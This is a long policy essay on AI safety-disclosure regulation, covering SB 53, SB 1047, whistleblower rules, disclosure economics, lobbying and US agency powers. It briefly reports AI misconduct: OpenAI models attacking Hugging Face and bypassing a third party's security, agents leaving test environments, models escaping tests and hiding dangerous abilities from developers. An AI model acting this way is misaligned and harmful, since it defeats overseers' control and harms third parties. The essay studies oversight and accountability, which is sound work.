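Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to pause development if a model became dangerous before it had suitable safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the original had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that Anthropic couldn't bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

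Karnofsky's explanation is a serious argument against thresholds that trigger a pause automatically. If crossing a threshold has severe consequences for the company, the people who interpret the tests have a strong reason to find that the model has not crossed it. Removing the threshold eliminates that temptation along with the protection the threshold offered. Another solution would be to have someone outside the company interpret the tests.

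The change did not violate SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic had published a separate and much less detailed document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. According to Gallagher, this framework defines tiers of risk but does not tie them to binding safeguards. The legal duties attached to a framework would therefore apply to this document and probably not to the detailed policy. SB 53's ban on misleading statements still covers what Anthropic says about how it manages catastrophic risk, including in the detailed policy, so Anthropic can drop a voluntary safeguard but cannot claim to be keeping it.

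Gallagher predicts that other developers will copy this approach. OpenAI published a separate legal framework a few months later, and says that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". One reasonable argument for keeping two documents is that a company penalized for missing ambitious goals might stop publishing them. But one would also expect this separation under a law that punishes broken promises without setting a minimum for what a developer must promise.

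OpenAI's legal document is the more demanding of the two in one respect, because only it has tiers for loss of control. Constantin reports that the company is also rewriting the Preparedness Framework after Astra approached its highest threshold for cyberattacks. A revision at that point could correct a threshold that testing had shown to be badly designed, or the company could use it to excuse a model that had crossed a good one. Outsiders can tell the difference only if the company publishes the old text, the new text and the results that prompted the change.

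Developers do sometimes keep to their own standards despite commercial pressure. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a new version of Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its instructions and authorisation, according to Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*. The decision is weaker evidence that the standard itself was right, because OpenAI both set it and judged whether the model had met it.

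### What employees can safely reveal

A watchdog exposed the missing tiers, a victim noticed the attack on Hugging Face, and an investigation produced the count of 80 incidents. None of these methods would reveal every breach. Suppose Harrow, the hypothetical developer, tested a model privately, disliked the result and raised its threshold before publishing anything. No victim would complain, and its public documents would be consistent. Only someone who worked there, or an auditor who examined the records, could expose the change.

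SB 53 gives some employees strong protection against retaliation for reporting concerns. If a worker shows that reporting a concern probably contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. Courts can order temporary relief while a case continues and can require a losing company to pay the employee's legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. Officers and directors do not receive reports that accuse them.

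But these protections apply only to a "covered employee", which the law defines as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the test environment and sees agents leaving it might not qualify, and a salesperson who learns that a customer's copy runs without its filters might not either. Contractors are even less protected, because the definition refers only to employees. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments narrowed eligibility.

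SB 53 preserves California's general whistleblower law for employees its own protections don't cover, so "illusion" is too strong a word. The text archived by AGORA specifically mentions those employees' right to report violations of SB 53. Even an engineer who doesn't work on safety therefore has some protection when reporting that a company has broken its framework. The gap is in reporting dangers that break no law. A safety researcher who reasonably believes that a lawful release poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger can report it under SB 53, but an engineer with the same evidence may not be able to rely on that protection. Much dangerous conduct could be lawful, because SB 53 lets developers write weak frameworks.

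The law also protects covered employees only when they disclose to certain recipients. Journalists are excluded, as are outside evaluators such as METR, though the evaluators might be best able to judge whether a test result is alarming. There are good reasons not to protect every disclosure to the press, since an employee could reveal how to bypass a safeguard. It is harder to see why an employee should risk dismissal for speaking to an evaluator the company has already trusted with confidential material.

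Employees may not know whether the law protects them until they need it. Developers must notify covered employees of their rights, so the company makes the first decision about who is covered. The dispute over the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October shows how differently a company and its staff can describe the same events. A worker who saw that dispute might reasonably hesitate to rely on a definition of "covered employee" that no court has interpreted.

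Lawmakers could make the protection much more useful by extending it to all employees and contractors, and to reports made to approved auditors. They could then require those auditors to investigate credible reports and tell the Attorney General what they found. Current law requires the Attorney General to publish anonymized information about covered employees' reports every year, starting in January 2027. A low number of reports could mean that developers are following their frameworks, or that people who know of violations don't feel safe reporting them.

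## Whether developers' gain from having no standard keeps one from being set

Without a common standard, a developer can choose easy tests and vague wording, and outsiders will struggle to show that it said anything false. It can also avoid the work of proving its claims. Harrow, the hypothetical developer, could write "we judged the risk low" in a minute, while a version that a regulator could check took weeks.

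Developers are also well placed to protect this advantage. They hold most of the information needed to write a standard, so legislators have to ask them what is feasible, and they can afford to lobby against proposals they dislike. Critics conclude that no strict standard will be set while developers profit from not having one. Each step is plausible, but a motive to block a rule does not prove that anyone blocked it. The argument also depends on all developers having the same interest, and an old result in economics suggests that they don't.

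### Why honest companies might disclose without a law

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) independently argue that companies with good products have strong reasons to reveal their quality voluntarily. Buyers assume that anything a seller withholds is unfavourable, so withholding information hurts the seller.

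Suppose three developers sell models with safety ratings of 9, 6 and 3. Buyers know the three ratings but not which model has which, and they will pay $1 for each point of safety they expect. If no developer discloses its rating, buyers expect the average and pay each developer $6. The best developer can earn $9 by proving its rating, so it does. Buyers now know that the two silent developers are rated 6 and 3, so they offer each of them $4.50. The middle developer therefore proves its rating too. Only the worst developer is still silent, and buyers can work out that its rating is 3.

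If AI safety worked like this, a disclosure law would add nothing. Hotz and Xiao point out that the result makes worries about uninformed consumers look misplaced, but they argue that voluntary and compulsory disclosure can lead to different outcomes. Industries behave as if the difference matters. The trade body for American hospitals, for example, opposed a proposal in 2000 to make them report fatal medical errors.

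### Why the result fails for safety claims

The three developers could prove their ratings at no cost. If buyers can't verify safety claims, all three can announce a 9, and buyers will ignore the announcements and pay each of them $6. A standard that revealed the true ratings would change what each one earns:

| True rating | Price when nobody can verify claims | Price under a standard | Change |
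|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | $6 | $9 | +$3 |
| 6 | $6 | $6 | None |
| 3 | $6 | $3 | −$3 |

Careful developers should therefore want a standard, and careless ones should oppose it. The middle developer has no reason to spend money on either side. But if complying cost $4, the careful developer would keep only $5 of its $9, which is less than it earned without the standard, so it would oppose the rule too. Opposition to a particular bill is therefore weak evidence that a company has something to hide.

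Buyers must also be able to compare the claims. If the best developer passes a hard test 70 per cent of the time and the worst passes an easy one 95 per cent of the time, a buyer who sees only the percentages will choose the worse model. Buyers must care about safety too, which is doubtful when most victims of a catastrophe would not be customers. If buyers paid nothing extra for safety, a careful developer would gain nothing by proving its safety claims.

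*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies disclosed less about risks than about capabilities, which fits this explanation. Customers pay for capabilities, and developers can compare them on shared benchmarks. The index also found that no company disclosed its safeguards in a form that outsiders could reproduce. Eight companies listed the kinds of safeguard they used, but only five linked them to specific risks. Fear of helping attackers may explain some of this, but it doesn't explain well why companies often don't name the outsiders who helped them evaluate risks.

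Company filings are a rougher test of whether companies disclose their own problems. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares corporate disclosures with 1,901 AI incidents, found that companies rarely began to disclose a type of risk after an incident of their own. The share disclosing any harm from AI grew from 13 per cent at the end of 2022 to 57 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and 27 per cent of all first disclosures of a risk type came in one quarter in early 2024. Companies seem to have been following general attention more than revealing their own records. But filings tend to describe risks broadly, so they are only indirect evidence about system cards.

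Fear of lawsuits can keep even a careful developer from disclosing risks. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested that without some legal protection, those who know about risks may have strong reasons to suppress the information.

#### When a warning helps a rival

A developer may also stay silent because publishing its evidence would spur a competitor. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that finds a verifiable danger and must decide whether to publish a warning. The warning lets others prepare defences, but it also suggests that the laboratory is ahead, which may lead a rival to speed up its own research.

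To illustrate the model, suppose that 60 per cent of laboratories with such a finding are well ahead, and that a rival will speed up if it thinks a warning is more than 50 per cent likely to have come from a laboratory that is well ahead. A warning is worth 5 to any laboratory, minus the effort of preparing it, which is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 10. If the rival speeds up, a laboratory that is well ahead loses 4 and any other loses 1.

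In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after half of the warnings. An advanced laboratory therefore expects to gain 5 − (½ × 4) = 3 from a warning, so it publishes only when preparation costs less than 3, which is 30 per cent of the time. A less advanced laboratory expects to gain 4.5, so it publishes 45 per cent of the time. Half of the published warnings come from advanced laboratories, which leaves the rival indifferent between speeding up and waiting.

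Advanced laboratories therefore warn least often, even though nobody in the model is careless and every warning is true. If a law made all laboratories publish, 60 per cent of warnings would come from advanced ones, and the rival would speed up every time. Developers thus have a reasonable case against public disclosure. Their case against confidential reports to an authority is weaker, and Ding finds that adding a confidential channel can sharply reduce the chance that a public warning sets off a race.

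This is theory, and Ding accepts that public records can't show whether Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Mythos Preview changed OpenAI's release plans. There is better evidence that developers respond to news of each other's progress. OpenAI says it began a targeted effort on a famous mathematical problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

### The veto of SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener's first AI safety bill, SB 1047, would have burdened developers far more than SB 53 later did. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to California's Attorney General and be able to switch off the models they controlled. The Attorney General could also have held them liable if those models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. The San Francisco Public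 Press counts 165 companies and organisations that registered opposition.

OpenAI (2024) set out its objections in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. It supported the aim of developing frontier models safely, but argued that the federal government should regulate them because they matter to national security and competition with China. It also argued that state agencies would compete with federal ones for scarce experts, and that engineers might leave California. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal efforts.

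Wiener answered that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because although OpenAI objects in the letter to state agencies enforcing safety plans for chemical and biological risks, it doesn't identify any duty that a developer couldn't carry out. The federal efforts it lists were mostly voluntary commitments, international declarations and bills that had not yet passed.

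Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 for different reasons. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could miss smaller but equally dangerous ones and give the public "a false sense of security" (Newsom, 2024). He also wanted a law informed by evidence about how AI was developing. He rejected the idea, close to OpenAI's main argument, that California had no role in national security risks.

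A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with a great deal of computing power, so the size threshold can't have been decisive by itself. He had an expert report by then, but the new bill was also much cheaper for developers. He had begun his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor in that position may worry about driving an industry away even if its lobbyists don't persuade him.

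### Who weakened SB 53

Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that a California Assembly committee approved SB 53 by nine votes to none in July 2025, after adding compulsory audits despite technology companies' objections. Lawmakers then cut the bill back on 29 August and again on 5 September, the second time with dozens of deletions and additions.

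| Late change to SB 53 | What the record shows about who wanted it |
|---|---|
| Removed third-party audits | Opponents, according to a committee analysis, which names no company |
| Cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million | The same analysis attributes it to opponents |
| Required reports of stolen model weights only if someone is hurt | Nobody has taken credit |
| Limited special whistleblower protection to certain safety staff | AI companies pressed for limits, according to a co-sponsor of the bill |
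| Lowered the number of casualties that defines a catastrophe from 100 to 50 | The committee's chair had questioned the higher figure |

The best evidence that companies influenced the bill concerns its whistleblower protections. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the publicity and economic harm from protecting too many insiders. Gandhi took the companies' concern about trade secrets seriously, so the companies also persuaded some of the law's supporters.

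The rest of the record on who shaped the amendments is incomplete. Wiener's spokesman said the amendments came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener also held discussions with TechNet, an industry group, and Anthropic provided "technical assistance". When the newspaper asked who had requested individual edits, his office said it could not answer. A formal records request produced letters to committees but no communications with Wiener or his staff, because the legislature withheld them under an exemption. Anthropic had hired a Sacramento lobbying firm, Niemela Pappas & Associates, but that does not show what the lobbyists asked for.

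Most of the deletions made it harder to detect or punish a false claim, as the incentive argument predicts, while the duty to publish a safety framework survived. A shortage of auditors is a weak explanation for removing the audits, because the July version already gave the industry until 2030 to prepare. The lower casualty figure, by contrast, made the law slightly broader.

Developers' public positions on regulation don't closely match how careful they are. Anthropic supported the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state rules, Google took no public position, and Meta launched a political fund to resist regulation. Yet Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks almost identical scores later that year. Either the scores leave out something important about the two companies, or a company's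 position depends heavily on things other than safety, such as political strategy.

The objections also changed with the bill. In 2024, investors and trade groups warned loudly that liability would harm small companies. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that the complaints about SB 53 concerned paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws, and that companies made them mostly in Wiener's office rather than in public. Some change was to be expected, since opponents criticise whatever a bill contains. But most frontier developers had also already agreed to write similar documents under the EU's code, so the main extra burden of SB 53 was publishing them.

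In New York, the outcome more closely matched what companies had requested. Leading the Future, a political fund that received millions of dollars from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, joined OpenAI in lobbying Governor Kathy Hochul to bring the RAISE Act into line with California's SB 53. The San Francisco Public Press, citing City & State New York, reported that Hochul then sent legislators a draft that replaced their whole bill with text taken almost word for word from the California law. The bill's sponsors resisted and saved some stronger provisions, but the final act omitted the bill's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

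### OpenAI's change of position

According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI dropped its opposition to SB 53 after the attack on Hugging Face, and in August 2026 became the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law. The monitoring duty it requested was narrow, covering conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This describes the Hugging Face attack well, but would not obviously cover a model that hid a dangerous ability from its own developer.

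OpenAI may have learned from the attack, or it may have wanted to repair its reputation. Its costs may also have changed, since it was already paying for much heavier monitoring of its models and a law would make its competitors pay too. All three explanations could be true. In any case, an incident moved a powerful developer from resisting a state law to asking for more of it within about a year.

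The company has also proposed a federal framework that includes evaluations of severe risks and transparency reports that readers could compare. The careful developer in the example would need comparable reports to earn its $9. But the Institute for Security and Technology considers the proposal a list of obligations that leaves out the work needed before the main ones could function. A developer gives up little by supporting a standard in principle while nobody has decided how to measure compliance.

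### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic has supported regulation more consistently than its rivals. In June 2026, it said it was time to "go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation of AI", and that state rules should stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposal, Quartz reports. Safety advocates were therefore surprised on 16 October, when Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress.

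Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes its main provisions:

- Outside evaluators would assess developers' models and practices, but they would need no licence and could certify themselves.
- The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. The court would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.
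- The department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model.
- Most state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois, would give way to the federal one.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the July version of the FRONTIER Act, though he thinks its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research are better.

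Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that the text did not include everything the company wanted, that the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse, and that the risk threshold came directly from California law. He promised to revise the section on state laws so that states could, for example, still set standards for evaluators.

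The point about the threshold is accurate but leaves out how the threshold is used. In SB 53, the figures of 50 people and $1 billion help determine which risks a developer has to assess and disclose. In the draft, they would help determine when the government may stop a model, and the danger would also have to be imminent. A definition that works for disclosure may be far too demanding as a condition for stopping a model.

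The draft is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 2025 argument that government standards would quickly become outdated. A law that no agency could update would become outdated too, and the states could no longer step in.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic put its business interests first. The company's record does make more sense if its interest in disclosure differs from its interest in limits on release. Anthropic argued in 2025 that published frameworks would help people distinguish responsible developers from irresponsible ones, which benefits a company that expects to compare well. An agency that can block models, however, could block Anthropic's too. The company's fear of abuse has some basis, since Hashim also describes it as the target of a capricious executive branch. But it could have been protected from a hostile administration without letting evaluators certify themselves.

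The draft might also have slowed other legislation. Newsquawk relayed a report by Punchbowl, a Washington news outlet, that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bipartisan bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the headline doesn't show whether Anthropic found the bill too strong or too weak. If the report is accurate, one company's objection was enough to delay the bill in either case.

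Developers do not always lobby together. In September 2026, Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

### Other reasons there is no strict standard

Scientific uncertainty would hold back a strict standard even if every developer wanted one. Nobody can yet write a reliable test for misalignment, and Newsom's request for better evidence in 2024 was reasonable. But this uncertainty is a better explanation for the absence of rules on how safe a model must be than for weak disclosure rules. California could have let an official read the redacted parts of a safety framework without settling any scientific dispute. SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General that access, but SB 53 does not.

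The fear of losing to China is a serious objection to rules that delay a release. Publishing test results causes much less delay, and confidential reports need not reveal anything to a foreign competitor. But Ding's model suggests one real drawback, because a rival in any country could treat a public warning as a sign that it was falling behind.

Gridlock in Congress explains much of the lack of a federal standard. AI bills have cleared committee but stalled before reaching the House floor. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) predicted a difficult path for the Great American AI Act and noted the White House's scepticism about strict requirements on companies. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework so far but thought its sweeping displacement of state laws would do more harm than good.

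Developers have contributed to this deadlock, because many of them want a single federal rule in place of state laws. But gridlock can't explain what happened in California. The legislature passed SB 1047, and it passed SB 53 by 57 votes to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate. With majorities that large, whether a bill became law probably depended more on the governor's willingness to sign it than on the number of votes.

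Some companies may want rules because they would burden rivals. This would help explain OpenAI's request for compulsory monitoring, and perhaps Anthropic's early support for disclosure. Such a company will support a standard but push for the version it already meets. Legislators can use its support while having someone else write the details.

### People who move between policy and industry

It is hard to get the details from someone else when developers hire many of the people who know them. The affiliation notes in the Carnegie guide by Singer and colleagues list 18 writers and advisers. Besides Cuéllar's move to Anthropic, the notes show that Dean Ball, who advised on the guide and had earlier proposed the certification plan, is now at OpenAI. They also show that Michael Chen went to California's Office of Emergency Services.

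According to the notes, all three did their work on the guide before they moved, and nothing in the notes suggests that a developer influenced it. The guide recommends more verification than SB 53 provides. The subtler risk is that a person who hopes to work for a developer next year may hesitate to recommend a rule that every developer would hate. Each departure also takes knowledge from the public side, though Chen's move shows that governments can recruit such people too.

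### How large the obstacle is

Developers' interest in having no standard makes one harder to set but does not prevent it. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have all passed laws despite it. It has been a greater obstacle to audits, penalties and powers to stop a release than to duties to publish. Even audit requirements can pass, since Illinois required annual audits less than a year after California dropped them.

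The obstacle also varies in strength between companies and over time. Anthropic helped pass one disclosure law and then proposed to displace it, while OpenAI fought that law and later asked for additions. Neither company behaved simply as a careful or a careless developer would in the economists' example. Their positions changed with the cost of each proposal, the power it would give officials, and recent incidents. Legislators would therefore get a more accurate picture of what is feasible by comparing several developers' private evidence than by relying on any one company's support or opposition.

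## Which institutions have the power to set a standard, and whether any has the duty

No American court can order Congress or a state legislature to pass a law on AI safety claims. Legislators who do nothing may lose votes, but they breach no legal duty. A legislature can, however, order an agency to write a rule by a certain date, and a court can then enforce that order.

### When a court can make an agency act

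The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US federal agencies make decisions, lets courts compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The Supreme Court limited this power in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). Conservation groups had sued to make the Bureau of Land Management keep off-road vehicles from damaging land in Utah that Congress might later protect as wilderness. The law required the bureau to keep the land suitable for that protection but let it choose how. The groups lost because a court can compel only a specific action that the law requires.

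The Court also gave an example of a duty that judges could enforce. In 1996, Congress ordered the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting networks, to write rules within six months on how telephone companies must connect their networks. If the FCC had missed the deadline, a court could have ordered it to issue the rules, but could not have told it what to put in them.

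A law requiring an agency to protect the public from dangerous AI would therefore give outsiders little to enforce. They could do much more with a law requiring the agency to specify, by 1 July 2027, which test results developers must publish, although the agency could still write a weak rule.

Even a specific duty can take years to enforce. In 2010, Congress ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to write a rule by April 2011 making oil, gas and mining companies disclose their payments to governments. The SEC finished late, and a court struck the rule down in 2013. The charity Oxfam sued, and in 2015 a judge found that the SEC was unlawfully withholding a replacement. The SEC adopted one in 2016, Congress cancelled it in 2017, and the SEC adopted the final version in December 2020, more than nine years after the original deadline. Most of today's frontier models would be long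 obsolete after a similar delay.

When no statute requires a rule, anyone can petition a federal agency to write one. The agency has to answer, and a court can review a refusal, but judges defer heavily to the agency's reasons. The best-known exception is *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court told the Environmental Protection Agency to reconsider its refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. That case depended on an existing law on air pollutants, and no comparable federal law covers dangerous AI models.

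A duty to write a rule is also separate from a duty to enforce it. Since 1985, federal courts have presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule against a violator.

The President can also order an agency to act, but outsiders generally can't enforce the order. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, states that it creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity by any party" (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025). An order cannot give an agency powers that Congress has withheld.

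### What each institution can do and what it must do

| Institution | Power over safety claims | Duty to write a standard | Means of enforcement | Independence from developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Can require any disclosure the Constitution allows | None | Can create penalties, licences or a new agency | Developers lobby members and fund campaigns |
| Commerce Department | Tests models through CAISI; has a contested power to demand information for national defence | None | None for voluntary tests | Depends on developers' cooperation for access |
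| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Can act against deceptive claims and demand information | None | Court orders; fines mainly for breaking an order or rule | Needs nothing from developers, but its chairman helps lead a task force that works with them |
| FCC | Probably none over AI models | Only to consider a standard, and only after Commerce acts | None without a new law | Few ties to developers, but must consult the White House's AI adviser |
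| SEC | Can require public companies to disclose what matters to investors | None for AI | Fines, orders and lawsuits by investors | Oversees thousands of companies, so no developer dominates its work |
| New York's AI office | May write rules under the RAISE Act from 2027 | None | State penalties | A state body inside the financial regulator |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Receives reports but can't set their contents | None, though it must review incident reports | Relies on the Attorney General to sue | A state body with no need of developers' money |
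| European Commission | Can write common rules if the code of practice is inadequate | Had to help others write the code | Fines, restrictions and recalls | Independent experts drafted the code after consulting developers |

The European Commission came closest to having a duty to set a standard. Article 56 of the AI Act required the Commission's AI Office to encourage and facilitate a code of practice, which had to be ready by 2 May 2025. The code appeared two months late. If the code had failed, the Act would have allowed, but not required, the Commission to write common rules itself.

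European courts can enforce a legal duty to set a standard. The European Commission missed a 2013 deadline to set criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. Sweden sued, and in 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. Governments can bring such cases much more easily than campaign groups can, so enforcing a similar duty for AI would depend partly on a member state being willing to sue.

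California and New York have not gone as far. California requires an agency only to recommend updates to SB 53's definitions, and New York does not require its office to write any rules.

### The order to consider a federal disclosure standard

Executive Order 14365 is the only current federal instruction that mentions a general disclosure standard for AI models. It required the Commerce Department to publish, by 11 March 2026, a list of "onerous" state AI laws, including any that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The FCC's chairman then had 90 days to begin a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state laws.

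The FCC therefore had to consider a standard but did not have to adopt one, and it had to act only after another department had finished its work. FCC chairman Brendan Carr promised to start a proceeding and said, "We're open-minded on where that goes," FedScoop reported.

Commerce missed its deadline, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). In a June commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom wrote that the department still had not published the list, which left the FCC "in limbo". There has been little sign of progress since. The FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026), issued in August, has no entry for an AI disclosure standard, and its only item with AI in the title is about robocalls. This is weak evidence, because the printed agenda covers only rules likely to affect many small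 businesses. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a late-November account of federal efforts to override state AI laws, doesn't mention an FCC proceeding on the standard either.

The delay shows how weak a duty in an executive order is. Trump could dismiss the official responsible, but a safety group that wanted the FCC to start work would have no legal claim against Commerce for the delay.

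If the FCC adopted a standard, it would probably lose in court. Bullock (2025) explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that an agency can generally displace state law only where Congress has given it authority to make rules on the subject. The Communications Act lets the FCC regulate telecommunications services, and an AI model isn't one. The Supreme Court has also made it harder for agencies to find large new powers in old statutes. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of overriding state AI laws, who calls trying to do so through the FCC "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

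State officials had already made a similar argument. In September 2025, the FCC asked whether it could override state AI laws. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025) announced a joint letter from more than 20 states opposing such a move. According to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*, the attorneys general denied that their laws were "remotely related" to limiting telecommunications networks.

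People who want more disclosure might not welcome an FCC standard. The order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy, so a standard written to satisfy it could require less than SB 53 and prevent California from requiring more.

The Commerce Department has a somewhat better legal basis for demanding information. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government investigate industries that matter to national defence. Under President Biden, the department used it to propose a rule requiring developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report regularly on their work, including the results of safety tests, but never finalised the rule. Bullock calls the attempt controversial, and this part of the Act lapses unless Congress periodically renews it. The reports would also have been confidential, so they would have helped only officials to check safety claims.

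### The FTC and claims that lack evidence

The FTC can already act against some unsupported safety claims. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the agency has long treated an objective claim as deceptive if the company had no reasonable basis for it. In 2025, the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. Independent testing found it 53 per cent accurate for general text. Workado had to stop making such claims without reliable evidence.

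The same approach could work against a developer that told customers its model had passed a particular safety test. It would be harder to use against a general assurance of safety, and the FTC cannot use Section 5 to punish a company for publishing nothing. The agency ordinarily cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, only for later breaking an order or rule. To write a rule on deceptive safety claims, it would have to show that such claims were widespread, and the required procedure often takes years.

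The FTC's power to collect information is more useful. Under section 6(b) of the same Act, it can order companies to answer detailed questions without accusing them of anything. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children. It could already send similar orders about how developers test their models for biological-weapons risks. The answers could show which disclosures every developer is able to make, though a one-off inquiry wouldn't set a standard.

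The agency has recently concentrated on a different kind of deception, in which companies distort their models' outputs to serve undisclosed ideological aims. On 1 July 2026, the FTC (2026) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement about this practice, which the executive order had required by March. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026), the proposal treats undisclosed steering of outputs as deception even if a company does it to satisfy a state law. Comments closed on 31 July, and in late November Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as proposed.

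The statement would have little effect on SB 53, which requires developers to publish documents but doesn't require them to change what their models say. If anything, the statement's reasoning favours disclosure, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a company that explained those refusals in its system card could more easily show that it had not misled users.

The FTC also claims that federal law preempts conflicting parts of state laws such as Colorado's original AI Act, which regulated discrimination by AI systems. A policy statement cannot normally preempt a state law by itself, as Bullock notes, though companies could cite it in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, told the agency that it has no authority to preempt state law.

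### Safety claims as statements to investors

Securities law already has the seven parts of an enforceable disclosure rule. Publicly traded companies must publish material facts in annual, quarterly and event-based reports. SEC staff can investigate false statements, and both the agency and investors can sue. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes using this system instead of inventing one for AI.

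Courts decide whether a possible event is material to a reasonable investor by weighing how likely it is and how large its effect would be. A one-in-ten chance of losing the company's main product would probably be material, but the same chance of losing a minor customer would not be.

#### The cyber incident rule as a model

Strauss and colleagues base their proposal on the SEC's 2023 rule on cyberattacks. A public company that suffers a material attack must report its nature, scope, timing and likely effects within four business days. Each year, it must also describe how it manages cyber risks and how its board oversees them. The company doesn't have to publish technical details that would hamper its response, and the US Attorney General can delay a report that would endanger national security or public safety.

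The four days begin when the company decides that the attack is material, which may be well after it discovers the attack. The rule forbids unreasonable delay in making that decision. A similar rule for AI would give developers the same discretion.

Strauss and colleagues believe that the cyber rule, together with enforcement, has made reports more timely and easier to compare. Enforcement could be especially relevant to AI. In 2024, the technology company Unisys agreed to pay $4 million after the SEC found that it had described cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk even though it knew intruders had stolen its data. A publicly traded AI developer would face a similar problem if it warned investors that its models "could" escape from a test after several had already escaped.

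The proposed AI version would add a category for AI incidents to companies' event reports and a section on AI risks to their annual reports. Strauss and colleagues' examples of a material incident include systematic model failures, major outages, errors that require helping many customers, and loss of access to an essential model from another company. All of these could harm the reporting company.

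The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case because OpenAI's models mainly harmed another company. If such a rule had applied to OpenAI, it might have argued that the attack was immaterial to a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. That would have been harder to argue once California began investigating, but by then the public already knew about the attack.

#### Cases over false AI claims

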